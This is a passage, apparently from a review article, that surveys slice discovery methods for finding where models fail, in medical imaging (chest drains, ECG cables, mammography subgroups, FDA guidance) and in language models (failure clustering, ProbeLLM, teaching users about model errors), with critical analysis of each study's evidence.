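Σ *w*ᵢ*ℓ*ᵢ + λ Σ *w*ᵢ*w*ⱼ*q*ᵢⱼ, subject to Σ *w*ᵢ ≤ α*n*

Here *ℓ*ᵢ is the model's loss on image *i*, *n* is the number of images, and α limits the slice to a chosen share of them. The first sum increases with the losses of the slice's members, and the second with the links between them. With λ set to 1, as in the benchmark tests, adding an image raises the total by its loss plus the number of its links to and from the slice. A correct prediction with a loss of 0.1 and eight links would add 8.1, whereas a mistake with a loss of 4 and no links would add 4. MCSD can therefore include images that the model got right.

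Yu and colleagues compared MCSD with three older methods on the 886 publicly available settings from Domino's benchmark, all of which use photographs. The table shows precision-at-10, with an overall average weighted by the number of settings.

| Method | Correlation (520) | Rare (118) | Noisy-label (248) | All (886) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCSD | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% | 52.9% |
| Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% | 42.7% |
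| Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% | 34.9% |
| PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% | 26.0% |

MCSD also had the highest compactness for every type of slice, as expected, since it maximises compactness. Its lead in precision is better evidence, because the planted slices were defined without reference to compactness. The researchers suggest using compactness to compare methods when no true slices are known. But among the three older methods, Spotlight had higher compactness than Domino on correlation slices, even though its precision was lower.

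### Why the benchmarks disagree

On this benchmark, Domino beat Spotlight and Spotlight beat PlaneSpot. The order was reversed on SpotCheck's coloured shapes, where PlaneSpot found 88% of the slices. The tests differ in at least four ways that could explain the reversal.

The first is the embedding. PlaneSpot and Spotlight normally search the audited model's final hidden layer, but Yu and colleagues gave the older methods CLIP embeddings. This suits Domino, which already uses CLIP. The change may have hurt PlaneSpot most, because it compresses the embedding to two dimensions. That compression may lose little when a network detects squares in images that vary in only a few features, but CLIP represents much more about a photograph than two numbers can hold. The change may have helped Spotlight, because Eyuboglu and colleagues found that CLIP worked better than the classifier's own features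 on such photographs.

SpotCheck and Domino's benchmark also produce errors differently. SpotCheck's mislabelling makes the model almost always wrong inside a slice and right 99% of the time elsewhere. Domino's benchmark uses milder methods to induce errors and leaves natural errors in place, so a slice discovery method may find those instead of the planted ones.

SpotCheck also lets each method return up to ten slices and tests whether they cover most of each true slice. Yu and colleagues scored only one discovered slice per method against the worst planted slice, measuring what share of the discovered slice's highest-ranked members belonged to the planted one. Under their scoring, a method that found the planted slice but ranked another slice first would do badly.

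Finally, SpotCheck's models have up to three error slices, each a narrow combination of features. When Plumb and colleagues planted a single broad slice in a model trained on COCO photographs, Domino did better than PlaneSpot, but PlaneSpot did better when there were several slices. Scoring only one slice per model could therefore favour Domino even if the embedding had not changed. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unclear.

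Papers can report quite different scores for the same method on datasets with the same name. Konforti and colleagues report a precision-at-10 of 0.53 for Domino on Waterbirds with an ordinary network, while *GH-ESD* reports 1.00. Konforti and colleagues had resampled the validation set so that birds on the wrong background were as rare as in training, whereas the official set has many more of them. On photographs from Domino's own benchmark, *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* reports 40% for Domino on rare slices and 60% on noisy-label slices, while Yu and colleagues found almost no difference between the two slice types.

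That paper's own method did better than Domino on all three types of slice in these photographs, scoring 65% on rare slices. It needs neither CLIP nor a list of concepts.

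## Slice discovery on medical images without subgroup labels

Researchers developed most slice discovery methods on everyday photographs, where anyone can judge what the images in a slice have in common. Medical images are harder because hospitals often do not record the details that would define a slice, and a developer without medical training may not recognise a pattern even after a method has isolated it. Medical applications were still rare in 2024, when *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues) named the 2020 chest drain study as one of the few.

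### A gap between men and women

Earlier researchers had found that chest X-ray models did better on men for some diseases and on women for others, even when the training set had equal numbers of women and men. One group ran experiments that ruled out its suspicion that breast shadows were hiding signs of disease. Olesen and colleagues used slice discovery to look for another explanation.

They trained a network to detect pneumothorax on CXR14 and another on CheXpert. Between each network's final hidden layer and its output they inserted an extra layer of 128 units, and trained only that layer. This compresses the features while keeping what the network uses for its predictions. They then fitted Gaussian mixtures to the sick and the healthy patients separately and ranked the clusters by Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the model's confidence *p*ᵢ and the truth *y*ᵢ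 (1 for sick, 0 for healthy):

Brier score = (1/*n*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

If the model gives a sick patient a 90% chance of disease, that patient adds 0.01 to the sum, and a sick patient given a 30% chance adds 0.49. The score does not depend on a threshold, and it works for a cluster of only sick patients, which has no AUC because there are no healthy patients to rank them against. Small clusters can have extreme scores by luck, so the researchers resampled each cluster many times and took the 2.5th percentile of its scores. The cluster with the highest value was chosen as the worst.

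The model's confidence in a pneumothorax was higher when the image showed a chest drain, in both collections, for both sexes, and whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax. A drain therefore reduces the model's error on sick patients and increases it on healthy ones. (One sentence in the paper has this the wrong way round, with more drains than average in the worst slice of sick patients. It contradicts the confidence results and is probably a slip.)

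Drains are not equally common in men and women, however.

| Patients | Men with a drain | Women with a drain |
|---|---|---|
| CXR14, pneumothorax | 49.5% | 42.8% |
| CheXpert, pneumothorax | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| CheXpert, no pneumothorax | 23.0% | 14.7% |

A model can therefore work better for one sex without using any sign of sex. An extreme example is a model that detects only drains. If a share *a* of the sick patients and a share *b* of the healthy ones have drains, its AUC is ½ + (*a* − *b*)/2. On the CheXpert figures, the AUC is 0.64 for men and 0.68 for women, because a larger share of healthy men have drains and would be false positives. In CXR14, relying on drains could favour men, whose pneumothoraces more often come with a drain, though the study had no drain labels for the healthy patients in that dataset.

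To test this explanation, Olesen and colleagues compared the AUC for men and women on CheXpert images with drains at their natural frequency, then on a set where drains were equally common in both sexes. The difference was significant in the first test (*p* < 0.001) but not in the second (*p* > 0.1). They conclude that reliance on drains causes a large part of the gap.

This is good evidence that drains matter, but a non-significant difference doesn't rule out a remaining gap. Only 972 CheXpert images had drain labels, so a modest gap would be hard to detect. The *p*-values also seem to come from comparing ten versions of the model, each trained on a different random split of the data. If all ten were tested on the same labelled images, a low *p*-value is evidence that the difference is consistent across models for these patients, but weaker evidence that it would appear in other patients.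 Patients in the best and worst slices also differed in their other diseases, and the researchers did not investigate whether this explained the gap.

The drain labels are uncertain too. Non-experts provided some of them, and images on which the labellers disagreed were left out. Fewer than half of the CXR14 pneumothorax cases have a drain according to these labels, compared with the 80% reported in 2020. Olesen and colleagues point out this discrepancy themselves.

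The researchers knew about drains before they began, but not what they would find for atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung. They noticed the cables of electrocardiogram (ECG) monitors in images from the best and worst slices, and labelled 100 images from each slice to check. Among patients without atelectasis, 95% of the images in the worst slice had cables, compared with 10% in the best. Among patients with atelectasis, 50% had cables in the worst slice and 99% in the best. The model evidently tends to predict atelectasis when an image shows cables.

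That took only 400 labels, because the researchers needed to label only the extreme slices. But they did not repeat the balanced test for cables, so the suggestion that cables explain the sex gap in atelectasis is still a hypothesis. Patients on a heart monitor are also likely to be sicker and to lie in bed for the X-ray, and the model could be responding to either of these rather than to the cables.

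Knowing the cause of a gap affects the choice of remedy. A developer who knows only that men and women have different scores may force the scores to be equal, often by making the model worse for the group it served better. If the developer also knows about the drains, they can try to reduce the model's reliance on them.

### Estimating the missing records

Auditors often know which properties they want to check, such as the patient's age or the type of camera, but their images lack those records. *Beyond Metadata* introduced CAPRA in July 2026 to estimate these properties from the image. Each property is an "axis" with a fixed set of values. For retinal photographs, the axes included age band, sex, camera, focus and illumination.

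A separate network predicts each axis. Its probabilities may be too confident, so CAPRA corrects them on a small set of images that do have records:

*q* = (1 − λ) · softmax(*s*/τ) + λ*C*

Softmax turns the network's raw scores, *s*, into probabilities, and a higher τ makes those probabilities less extreme. *C* is how often each true value occurred among images in the small labelled set with the same predicted value, and λ sets how much weight *C* gets. Suppose the network gives an 80% probability that a patient is between 55 and 64, but only 60% of the labelled images with that prediction came from patients of that age. With λ at 0.5, the corrected probability is 70%.

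CAPRA then multiplies each axis's trust score, which measures how well the networks predict the axis, by the gap in the model's performance between the axis's values, and uses the result to weight the axis. If image quality had a trust score of 0.9 and a gap of 5 points, and age had a trust score of 0.6 and a gap of 18 points, age would get 71% of the weight. In the retina data, image quality had the highest trust score, but age had the larger gap and received the most weight. The auditor can inspect the gaps, or retrain the model with extra weight on images that probably belong to the values where it performs worse. CAPRA can also pass the estimated groups to another repair method.

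CAPRA does not need subgroup records for the images it audits, but somebody has to choose the axes and collect records for the small set. For the retina model, CAPRA achieved most of its benefit once 2% to 5% of the data had records. It can therefore check known subgroups when records are scarce, but it could not have discovered the chest drains unless "drain" was already one of the axes.

*Beyond Metadata* tests CAPRA with five repair methods on three tasks: grading diabetic eye disease, classifying skin lesions, and detecting fluid around the lungs in CheXpert X-rays. The methods are group DRO, JTT, DFR (which retrains only the final layer on balanced data), DPE (which combines several varied classifiers), and GSR (which reweights examples by their estimated influence). The table shows worst-group accuracy without and with CAPRA, excluding very small groups.

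| Method | Eye | Skin | Chest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO with discovered groups | 51.5% → 69.9% | 20.5% → 33.2% | 48.1% → 61.4% |
| JTT | 60.3% → 73.2% | 27.6% → 41.0% | 61.5% → 66.9% |
| DFR | 65.7% → 70.4% | 26.8% → 28.0% | 77.7% → 74.5% |
| DPE | 66.9% → 79.0% | 39.1% → 49.4% | 69.6% → 71.5% |
| GSR | 61.0% → 64.4% | 34.1% → 41.1% | 66.2% → 68.3% |

Worst-group accuracy rose in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on each class, rose in 11. Some of the largest gains were over weak baselines. For example, group DRO's balanced accuracy on skin lesions rose from 33.8% to 72.9%, but according to the paper, this version of group DRO is not well suited to the task.

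On chest X-rays, the best method was DFR without CAPRA. Adding CAPRA lowered DFR's balanced accuracy from 89.5% to 81.0% and also reduced its worst-group accuracy. It lowered JTT's balanced accuracy by 2.4 points. The paper's explanation is that DFR had already captured most of the subgroup structure, so there was little left to gain. That could explain why CAPRA didn't help, but not why balanced accuracy fell by 8.5 points. CAPRA's estimated groups matched the true records least well on chest X-rays, so retraining may have put extra weight on the wrong images.

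For an audit, it matters more whether the estimated groups show the same failures as the true groups. The next table shows agreement with the true groups on the axis where the model's failures were largest, and gives the gaps in percentage points. ExMap groups images by clustering heat maps.

| Data | CAPRA's agreement | ExMap's agreement | Gap between true groups | Gap between CAPRA's groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
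| Eye | 83.3% | 37.4% | 4.9 | 19.0 |
| Skin | 81.7% | 27.8% | 33.4 | 10.8 |
| Chest | 70.5% | 84.2% | 6.3 | 22.5 |

CAPRA recovered the groups far better than ExMap on eye and skin images. On chest X-rays it did worse than ExMap, and slightly worse than simply clustering the images (72.2%). *Beyond Metadata* counts a smaller gap as a better result, but an auditor wants the estimated gap to be close to the true one. CAPRA overstated the gap by 14 points on eye images and 16 on chest X-rays, and understated it by 23 on skin images.

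The axis with the largest performance gap also changed with the type of image. When results were grouped by true records, balanced accuracy differed by up to 18.2 points between age bands for the retina model and by 50.3 points between parts of the body for the skin model. An audit plan written for one type of image may therefore omit the axis that matters most for another.

### Can a network's features hide a failure?

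*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, an October 2026 study by researchers at the company AZmed, argues that clustering a network's features often cannot reveal failures caused by the scanner, exposure or processing software, because training encourages the network to ignore them.

The researchers instead describe each image by its frequencies. A Fourier transform expresses an image as a sum of waves. Low frequencies carry broad light and dark areas, and high frequencies carry sharp edges and noise. For each frequency, the method averages the strength of the waves over all directions, which reduces an X-ray to a single curve. Two X-rays count as similar if their curves have the same shape:

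distance = 1 − correlation between the two curves

If one curve is exactly twice as high as the other everywhere, their distance is 0, so the distance depends on differences in sharpness but not in overall signal strength. The researchers cluster these curves without using the network. Their main technique starts with every image in its own cluster and keeps merging the closest pair of clusters until the remaining ones are too far apart. It then pools all clusters with fewer than ten images into one group of outliers.

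The researchers trained models on CheXpert, a chest X-ray dataset, to detect atelectasis (collapse of part or all of a lung), pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material instead of air). They tested the models on CheXpert and on three datasets collected elsewhere: CXR14, MIMIC from Boston and PadChest from Spain.

In the first experiment, AUC varied more between frequency clusters than between random groups with the same sizes and the same mix of sick and healthy patients, sometimes almost twice as much. But the researchers had pooled all four collections, which weakens this evidence. Hospitals use different equipment, so the clusters may largely have sorted the images by hospital. The model's AUC for atelectasis was 0.739 on MIMIC and 0.888 on PadChest, and differences in patients or labels could explain that gap without any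 effect from the frequencies. Random groups drawn separately within each hospital would have been a better comparison.

The second experiment avoids this problem by clustering each collection separately. The table shows how far the AUC on the outliers was above or below the AUC on the whole test set.

| Finding | PadChest | MIMIC | CXR14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidation | −0.072 | −0.190 | −0.021 |
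| Atelectasis | +0.043 | −0.209 | −0.041 |
| Pleural effusion | +0.036 | −0.127 | −0.190 |

The model did worse on seven of the nine groups, and the average drop over all nine was 0.086. Two established detectors of unusual images, run for comparison, picked out groups with average drops of only 0.025 and 0.032. For pleural effusion in CXR14, the AUC was 0.645 on the outliers, while the lowest for any group defined by age, sex or direction of view was 0.824. This comparison is rather uneven, because men or women make up around half of a collection and a small group can score much lower by chance. The outliers also share nothing except being unusual, so it would be hard to describe them as a slice or collect more examples.

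The argument about ignored differences contradicts itself if taken literally. A network's prediction depends only on its features, so if the features contained no trace of the scanner, the scanner could not change the prediction or cause an error. Sohoni and colleagues relied on the same reasoning for GEORGE.

A milder version is plausible. Suppose that blur hides small effusions, so the network gives blurred X-rays of sick patients much the same features as sharp X-rays of healthy ones. Clustering the features of the sick patients would find a group of missed cases, but those features would not show that the images were blurred. The user would know that the model had missed some patients but not why, which a frequency curve could explain.

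The study does not show how often this happens, because it never clusters the network's features and compares the two sets of slices. The results also have a simpler possible explanation. On CheXpert, where the model was trained, it did not perform markedly differently on the outliers than on the other clusters. The researchers reasonably infer that the model had learned to handle the variation in its training images. If so, the failures outside CheXpert came from kinds of images that the network had never learned to ignore, and its features may well register those.

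The frequency curves may also have lost some relevant detail. The researchers warn that resizing an image changes its high frequencies, but they resized every X-ray to a height of 224 pixels before analysing it. Olesen and colleagues' results suggest that a model's own features are useful for finding slices defined by objects the model relies on, such as drains and cables. Nobody has yet directly compared the two approaches on slices defined by scanner or image processing.

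### Subgroups chosen in advance

Most medical studies report a result for each of several subgroups chosen before the study begins, rather than searching for slices. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports such results from a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI. In the AI group, an AI system assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them. In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram.

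Screening with AI detected 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and both groups had a specificity of 98.5%. The trial also planned to measure sensitivity by age, breast density and type of cancer. Sensitivity improved consistently across ages and densities. It improved for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue, and an overall figure would not have shown this difference.

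AI can improve sensitivity in every subgroup and still miss a larger share of cancers in some than in others. In *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, Hall (2026) reports that among women with extremely dense breasts, sensitivity was 71.1% with AI and 60% without. Sensitivity rose more for these women than average, but screening with AI still missed 29% of their cancers, compared with 19.5% overall.

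Even a trial of this size has few cancers to divide among subgroups. The published rates imply about 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other group. A subgroup with a tenth of one group's cancers would have around 40, so detecting or missing one cancer would change its measured sensitivity by 2.5 percentage points.

Gommers and colleagues also describe the cancers that screening missed. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon had warned that a model could match doctors' overall sensitivity while missing mainly the aggressive cases. The trial found no sign of this, though its comparisons are only descriptive. Among cancers diagnosed between screenings, 75 were invasive in the AI group and 89 in the other group. Without luminal A cancers, a less aggressive subtype, the counts were 43 and 59.

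The trial could report only on what its organisers had recorded. It had no data on race or ethnicity, and it used one AI system and one manufacturer's mammography machines. A failure specific to another machine, or to a feature that nobody recorded, would not appear in any of the trial's subgroups.

### What the FDA asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices in January 2025. It warns that good performance in some subgroups can mask poor performance in others, and that a model may learn features of its study data unrelated to the disease. It recommends that companies plan subgroup analyses by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease variables, hospital, equipment and other factors that could affect the device. It also recommends that labelling give subgroup results at each operating threshold, which would help reveal a failure like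 the hip-fracture detector's, where sensitivity fell while AUC barely changed.

The requirements for sample size are looser. A subgroup needs enough patients for a statistically sound test only if the company makes a specific claim about that subgroup. Otherwise, the FDA asks for "reasonable numbers" of patients. A company without demographic data can explain why the data are missing, why its evaluation is still adequate, and how it has controlled the risk.

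The draft also describes how a slice can be lost before the analysis starts. Some devices reject low-quality images, but the rejected images may actually be the difficult cases. The FDA recommends recalculating performance as if the model had failed on every rejected image. If a device rejects 10% of images and is right on 95% of the rest, its worst-case accuracy is 85.5%.

The list would not necessarily have exposed the reliance on chest drains. A company would have to treat drains as a relevant factor if it knew about the reliance, but otherwise it would have no reason to record them. Slice discovery could help to find such factors, though it fits awkwardly with the FDA's advice to fix the analysis plan beforehand, because discovered slices are by definition unplanned. A company could search its development data first, then add any suspicious slices to the plan for the final test.

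None of this is binding, and the guidance was still a draft in October 2026. The FDA had put the final version on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026, but Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that it is now among the top priorities for fiscal 2027.

The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices so far, mostly in radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most qualified by being "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale. Congress has asked the FDA whether it needs new powers to monitor how such devices perform after release. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the devices cleared by December 2025 to a registered prospective trial, and found that the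 studies often had small, homogeneous patient groups and limited subgroup analyses.

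## Finding clusters of failures in language models

Most of the models in the earlier cases choose from a fixed list of labels. A language model answers an open question in free text, so there is no confusion matrix for a method like Domino to start from. A program or a second language model has to grade each answer, and if the grader keeps making the same mistake, the answers it misgrades can look like an error slice.

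The topic of a question may also be a poor predictor of whether a model will fail. A model that ignores length limits can get both a poem and a legal summary wrong, and two wrong answers about chemistry may have nothing else in common. Grouping failures by the wording of the prompt may not help either. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) sorted failures of a Qwen model into 12 clusters by how the prompt had been reworded, but found no clean rule that held across questions.

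Developers can generate new questions to find failures that an existing dataset doesn't contain. They can also test a suspected weakness directly, provided they know the right answers to the new questions.

### Grouping tasks by which models fail them

*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) groups tasks mainly by which models fail them. It covers pass or fail results from 18 models on 2,664 tasks from six benchmarks in mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and following instructions. It clusters the 1,253 tasks that at least one of four OpenAI and Anthropic models failed.

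Each task has two vectors. One is an embedding of its text, and the other has 18 entries, one for each model, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The program scales both vectors to length 1 and joins them:

*z* = [α · text, (1 − α) · results]

The mixing weight α sets how much the text counts. Saban uses 0.1, so the squared distance between two tasks is 0.01 times the squared distance between their texts plus 0.81 times the squared distance between their results. A difference in results therefore counts 81 times as much as an equal difference in text.

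UMAP then compresses each joined vector to 30 numbers, and the HDBSCAN algorithm groups densely packed points into clusters, leaving out isolated points as noise. The final version has 25 clusters, most of which mix tasks from more than one benchmark. GPT-5.4 reads the five tasks nearest each cluster's centre and then names the cluster.

| α | Silhouette score | Clusters | Tasks left out as noise |
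|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (results only) | 0.21 | 16 | 20.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.119 | 25 | 3.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.28 | 14 | 23.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 12 | 26.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.08 | 8 | 16.4% |
| 1 (text only) | 0.09 | 15 | 45.2% |

Saban says the silhouette score determined the choice of 0.1 for α, but the score is higher at 0, 0.3 and 0.5. A better argument for 0.1 is that it leaves out the fewest tasks. A silhouette score of 0.119 is low in any case, which means the boundaries between clusters are blurred.

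### What the permutation test establishes

Saban used a permutation test to check whether the clusters could be due to chance. The test shuffled each model's results among the tasks, which kept the model's pass rate but removed any tendency for models to fail the same tasks. It then recalculated the silhouette score using the original cluster assignments. The real data, which formed 23 clusters in this run, scored 0.140. The 1,000 shuffles averaged −0.085, and none reached 0.140.

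The test is good evidence that the results are not independent of one another, but weak evidence for these particular clusters. HDBSCAN chose the cluster assignments to fit the real data, so they were bound to fit shuffled data worse. The same would happen with clusters found in random noise. A fairer test would cluster each shuffled dataset afresh and compare the best scores, but Saban avoided this because of the computation required. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) uses decoys to guard against chance patterns.

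Even a fairer test of this kind could not show that each cluster represents a separate weakness. If some tasks are harder than others, models will tend to fail the same ones, and shuffling will destroy that pattern too.

Another problem is that 55% of all the entries are missing. Twelve of the models are older open ones whose results come from an archived leaderboard. If the other six models have complete results, these twelve lack about 83% of theirs. Saban fills each gap with the model's average pass rate. Filling the gaps with zeros instead gives ten clusters and a silhouette score of 0.774, so the number of clusters and the score both depend heavily on how the program fills the gaps.

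The scoring also looks doubtful. All four of the OpenAI and Anthropic models failed 356 of the 500 questions (71%) from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. If the four models had guessed independently among the four options, they would all have been wrong on only about 32% of the questions. All four also failed 453 of 500 short Python exercises from one benchmark, but only four of 164 from another. Saban doesn't explain these results, and a grading fault seems more likely than such an uneven pattern of ability. MMLU and the first Python benchmark supply three-quarters of the tasks in the clusters, so some clusters may reflect grading errors instead of model failures.

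The cluster names are also unreliable. In an earlier version with 15 clusters, a second language model classified only 54.7% of sampled tasks as fitting their cluster's name. The figure was 93.3% for arithmetic clusters but 30% for the parts of the largest cluster.

### Using the clusters to test another model

Clusters with blurred boundaries could still be useful for choosing test questions. Saban held out one model at a time, rebuilt the clusters from the other 17, and tried to rank the held-out model's weaknesses from a small sample of tasks. Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree, where 1 means they are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. With 50 tasks spread across the clusters, τ was 0.81, so about 90% of pairs of clusters were in the right order. It was 0.34 for 50 random tasks and 0.64 for 50 tasks spread across the benchmarks.

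The advantage disappeared with 100 tasks, where sampling by cluster scored 0.74 and sampling by benchmark scored 0.76. The result for 50 tasks is also puzzling, because the method is supposed to take at least three tasks from every cluster, which would require 75 tasks for 25 clusters. The rebuilt versions may have had fewer clusters.

In another test, Saban predicted whether a held-out model would fail more than half of the tasks in a cluster by looking at the most similar of the other models. This gave an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.74 for a majority vote of all the other models. However, the 18 models include several from the same families, such as three sizes of Llama 2, and prediction is easier when another model from the same family is available. Saban does not claim that the clusters would carry over to much stronger models.

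The same procedure had a silhouette score of 0.92 on 363 longer conversations tested on five models. A high score is easy to get here because five pass or fail results have only 32 possible combinations, so many conversations have identical vectors and form tight clusters. The largest cluster contains 162 conversations, mostly long ones, that all five models failed. That suggests length was a problem for all of them, but conversations that all five failed for other reasons would be in the same cluster.

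### Asking a person to confirm a few examples

None of these scores shows that a person would recognise a cluster as one kind of failure. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) adds a human annotator to the search. The program trains a small classifier on a few examples labelled as inside or outside a slice, then picks another example for the annotator to label. It retrains the classifier with the new label and repeats the process. The most efficient strategies picked the examples on which the classifier was least certain.

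The tests used online comments from a toxicity dataset, represented by the internal activations of the language model Llama 3.1 8B. For a slice called "disagree", based on readers' reactions to the comments, the best classifier was 85.8% accurate after 250 labels, or 2% of the 12,504 available. A simpler classifier that used a sparse autoencoder reached 83.0% with 1,000 labels. A sparse autoencoder converts the activations into a longer list of features, most of which are zero for any one comment.

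Slices based on identity, such as comments about women or Christians, needed only a few hundred labels. Some slices based on readers' reactions hardly improved with fewer than 1,000, probably because such comments have few words in common.

The savings are promising, but accuracy can be misleading for an uncommon slice. If 80% of comments were outside the slice, a classifier that always answered "outside" would be 80% accurate. The 85.8% is also the best result from several combinations of settings, so a user who tries only one should expect a lower result.

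The dataset's creators had already defined all these slices, and an annotator has to know what a slice's members have in common before confirming them. The method is therefore better at collecting the rest of a suspected slice than at finding a new one. SemSlicer also collects a slice's members, but from a written phrase, so confirming examples may be most useful when a pattern is easy to recognise but hard to put into words.

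### Generating questions to find more failures

*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write new questions, starting from those in a benchmark, whereas Zhang and colleagues searched an existing dataset. ProbeLLM alternates between two kinds of search. A broad search produces questions on topics unlike those already covered, and a local search makes small changes to an earlier question, such as replacing a name or a property. The model that writes the questions can search the web and run Python code to work out the correct answers.

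ProbeLLM arranges the questions in a tree, where each new question branches off the one that inspired it. To decide where to continue, it gives each candidate question the score

*E*/*N* + β√(ln *M*/*N*)

*N* is the number of new questions tried from that candidate, *E* is how many of those the model got wrong, and *M* is the number tried from the candidate's parent. Suppose β is 1 and *M* is 20. A candidate with eight failures in 16 tries scores 0.93, and one with a single failure in four tries scores 1.12. ProbeLLM continues from the second, because four tries are too few to show that the area is unproductive.

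It then clusters the failures. Each failure's embedding covers both the question and GPT-5.2's description of how the answer was wrong, so the clusters do not depend on topic alone. A language model names each cluster based on a few typical failures, failures at the cluster's edge, and the most similar questions that the evaluated model answered correctly. Including the correctly answered questions should help prevent descriptions that are too broad, as in the case of the zebras with people.

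With 500 new questions per model, ProbeLLM found 19 clusters of failures for Llama 3.1 8B and 11 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with four and two from failures on existing benchmark questions. But the new clusters were much smaller, so some of the increase may come from dividing the same weaknesses more finely. Between 32% and 51% of cases fitted no cluster in the five models for which Huang and colleagues report this figure.

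The number of clusters fell from 16 for GPT-3.5 to five for GPT-5.2, but GPT-5.2 also had fewer failures to cluster. It failed about 115 of its 400 questions, while GPT-3.5 failed about 300. The drop therefore may not mean that newer models have fewer kinds of weakness. The count evidently also depends on which model writes the questions. GPT-5.2 wrote its own, and when Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Llama 3.3 70B wrote them instead, ProbeLLM found ten clusters of failures in GPT-5.2.

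Human reviewers judged 93.6% of ProbeLLM's reference answers correct, which is fairly good, but wrong reference answers matter more as models improve. If the other 6.4% all produced apparent failures, they would account for more than a fifth of the failures recorded for GPT-5.2. ProbeLLM is also limited to questions with a definite answer, so it can't yet search for weaknesses in how models write essays or give advice.

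*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is a successor for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. It tests the suspected cause of a failure by building new tasks that keep that cause but change the setting. For example, if an agent analysed a spreadsheet but did not save its report, a new task might ask for a report on a database. *ProbeAgent* uses three or more such tasks and attributes the error to the agent if it recurs in at least two-thirds of them. This comes closer than clustering to showing that a failure is systematic, although an error counts as recurring in a task if it appears in any of several attempts.

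### When a language model explains the errors

These methods rely on language models to describe what went wrong, which is harder than judging whether an answer is right. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, Beesetty (2026) had one model sort mathematical errors made by twelve models into categories. About half of the failures had evidence for more than one category, and the program assigned each failure to the first category that matched. The share assigned to one category, for cases where a model noticed a necessary detail but then dropped or misused it, ranged from 26.4% to 76.4% depending on the order in which the program checked the categories.

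Native speakers of the eleven languages in the test almost always agreed with the model about whether an answer was correct (κ = 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but their agreement with it about which errors belonged in the category was barely above chance (κ = 0.09). When the model received the clearer instructions given to the human reviewers, its agreement with a second group of reviewers rose from 0.15 to 0.64, close to the 0.66 between the two groups of people. A cluster's name may therefore depend on the wording of the prompt that produced it.

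### Teaching people where a model fails

A description of a weakness could help ordinary users decide when not to trust a model. Mozannar and colleagues had earlier clustered a model's errors, described them automatically and taught the descriptions to users. This improved users' accuracy when they worked with an image model but not when they answered MMLU questions with GPT-3.5. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated which step had failed.

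They first checked whether there were any concentrated failures to teach, using labels that already existed for school mathematics problems and MMLU questions. For each group, they calculated

coverage = errors in the group / all errors

error ratio = errors in the group / correct answers in the group

They considered a group worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model got at least one question in three wrong. GPT-4o had one such group among 49 school mathematics skills, covering 11.2% of its errors. GPT-3.5 had five, covering 37.6%. Most errors in this dataset therefore lay outside these groups. On MMLU mathematics, every subject met the threshold for GPT-3.5. That is useful for a user to know, but it shows that the model was weak at mathematics in general and doesn't identify an error slice within it.

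The next step was to test whether automatic methods could recover the known groups. A language model rated each group's closest generated description from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). Giving GPT-4o all the errors and asking what they had in common scored between 2.9 and 4.5 on the seven combinations of model and dataset, while the clustering method from the earlier study scored between 2.4 and 3.1. Stringham and colleagues found that descriptions rated 3 often left out something important, so poor descriptions could explain the earlier failure. Clustering was not always worse, as another clustering method had the highest score on MMLU mathematics (4.5), though it had the lowest on health questions (1.7). Inventing extra patterns doesn't lower a method's score.

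Finally, 20 people said whether they would use the AI for each of 20 MMLU questions, then learned the descriptions from the earlier study and judged the same questions again. Eighteen of them became better at predicting when the AI would fail, and the average improvement was large and statistically significant (*p* = 0.0009). This study tested whether people could apply descriptions they were given, while Johnson and colleagues had tested whether people could form correct ones from images.

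No control group saw the questions twice without the teaching, so practice may explain some of the gain. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, because recruiting online had produced too many unusable answers. Teaching also made predictions worse in four subjects. Accuracy fell from 50% to 8% on machine learning questions and from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios, apparently because people applied descriptions to questions that the descriptions did not fit. People can know that the AI is likely to be wrong without knowing the right answer, which may be why the earlier study found no improvement in their final accuracy.

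### The newest models

The best current models make far fewer mistakes on simple questions than older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that are meant to be easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to answer all four variants correctly four times each.

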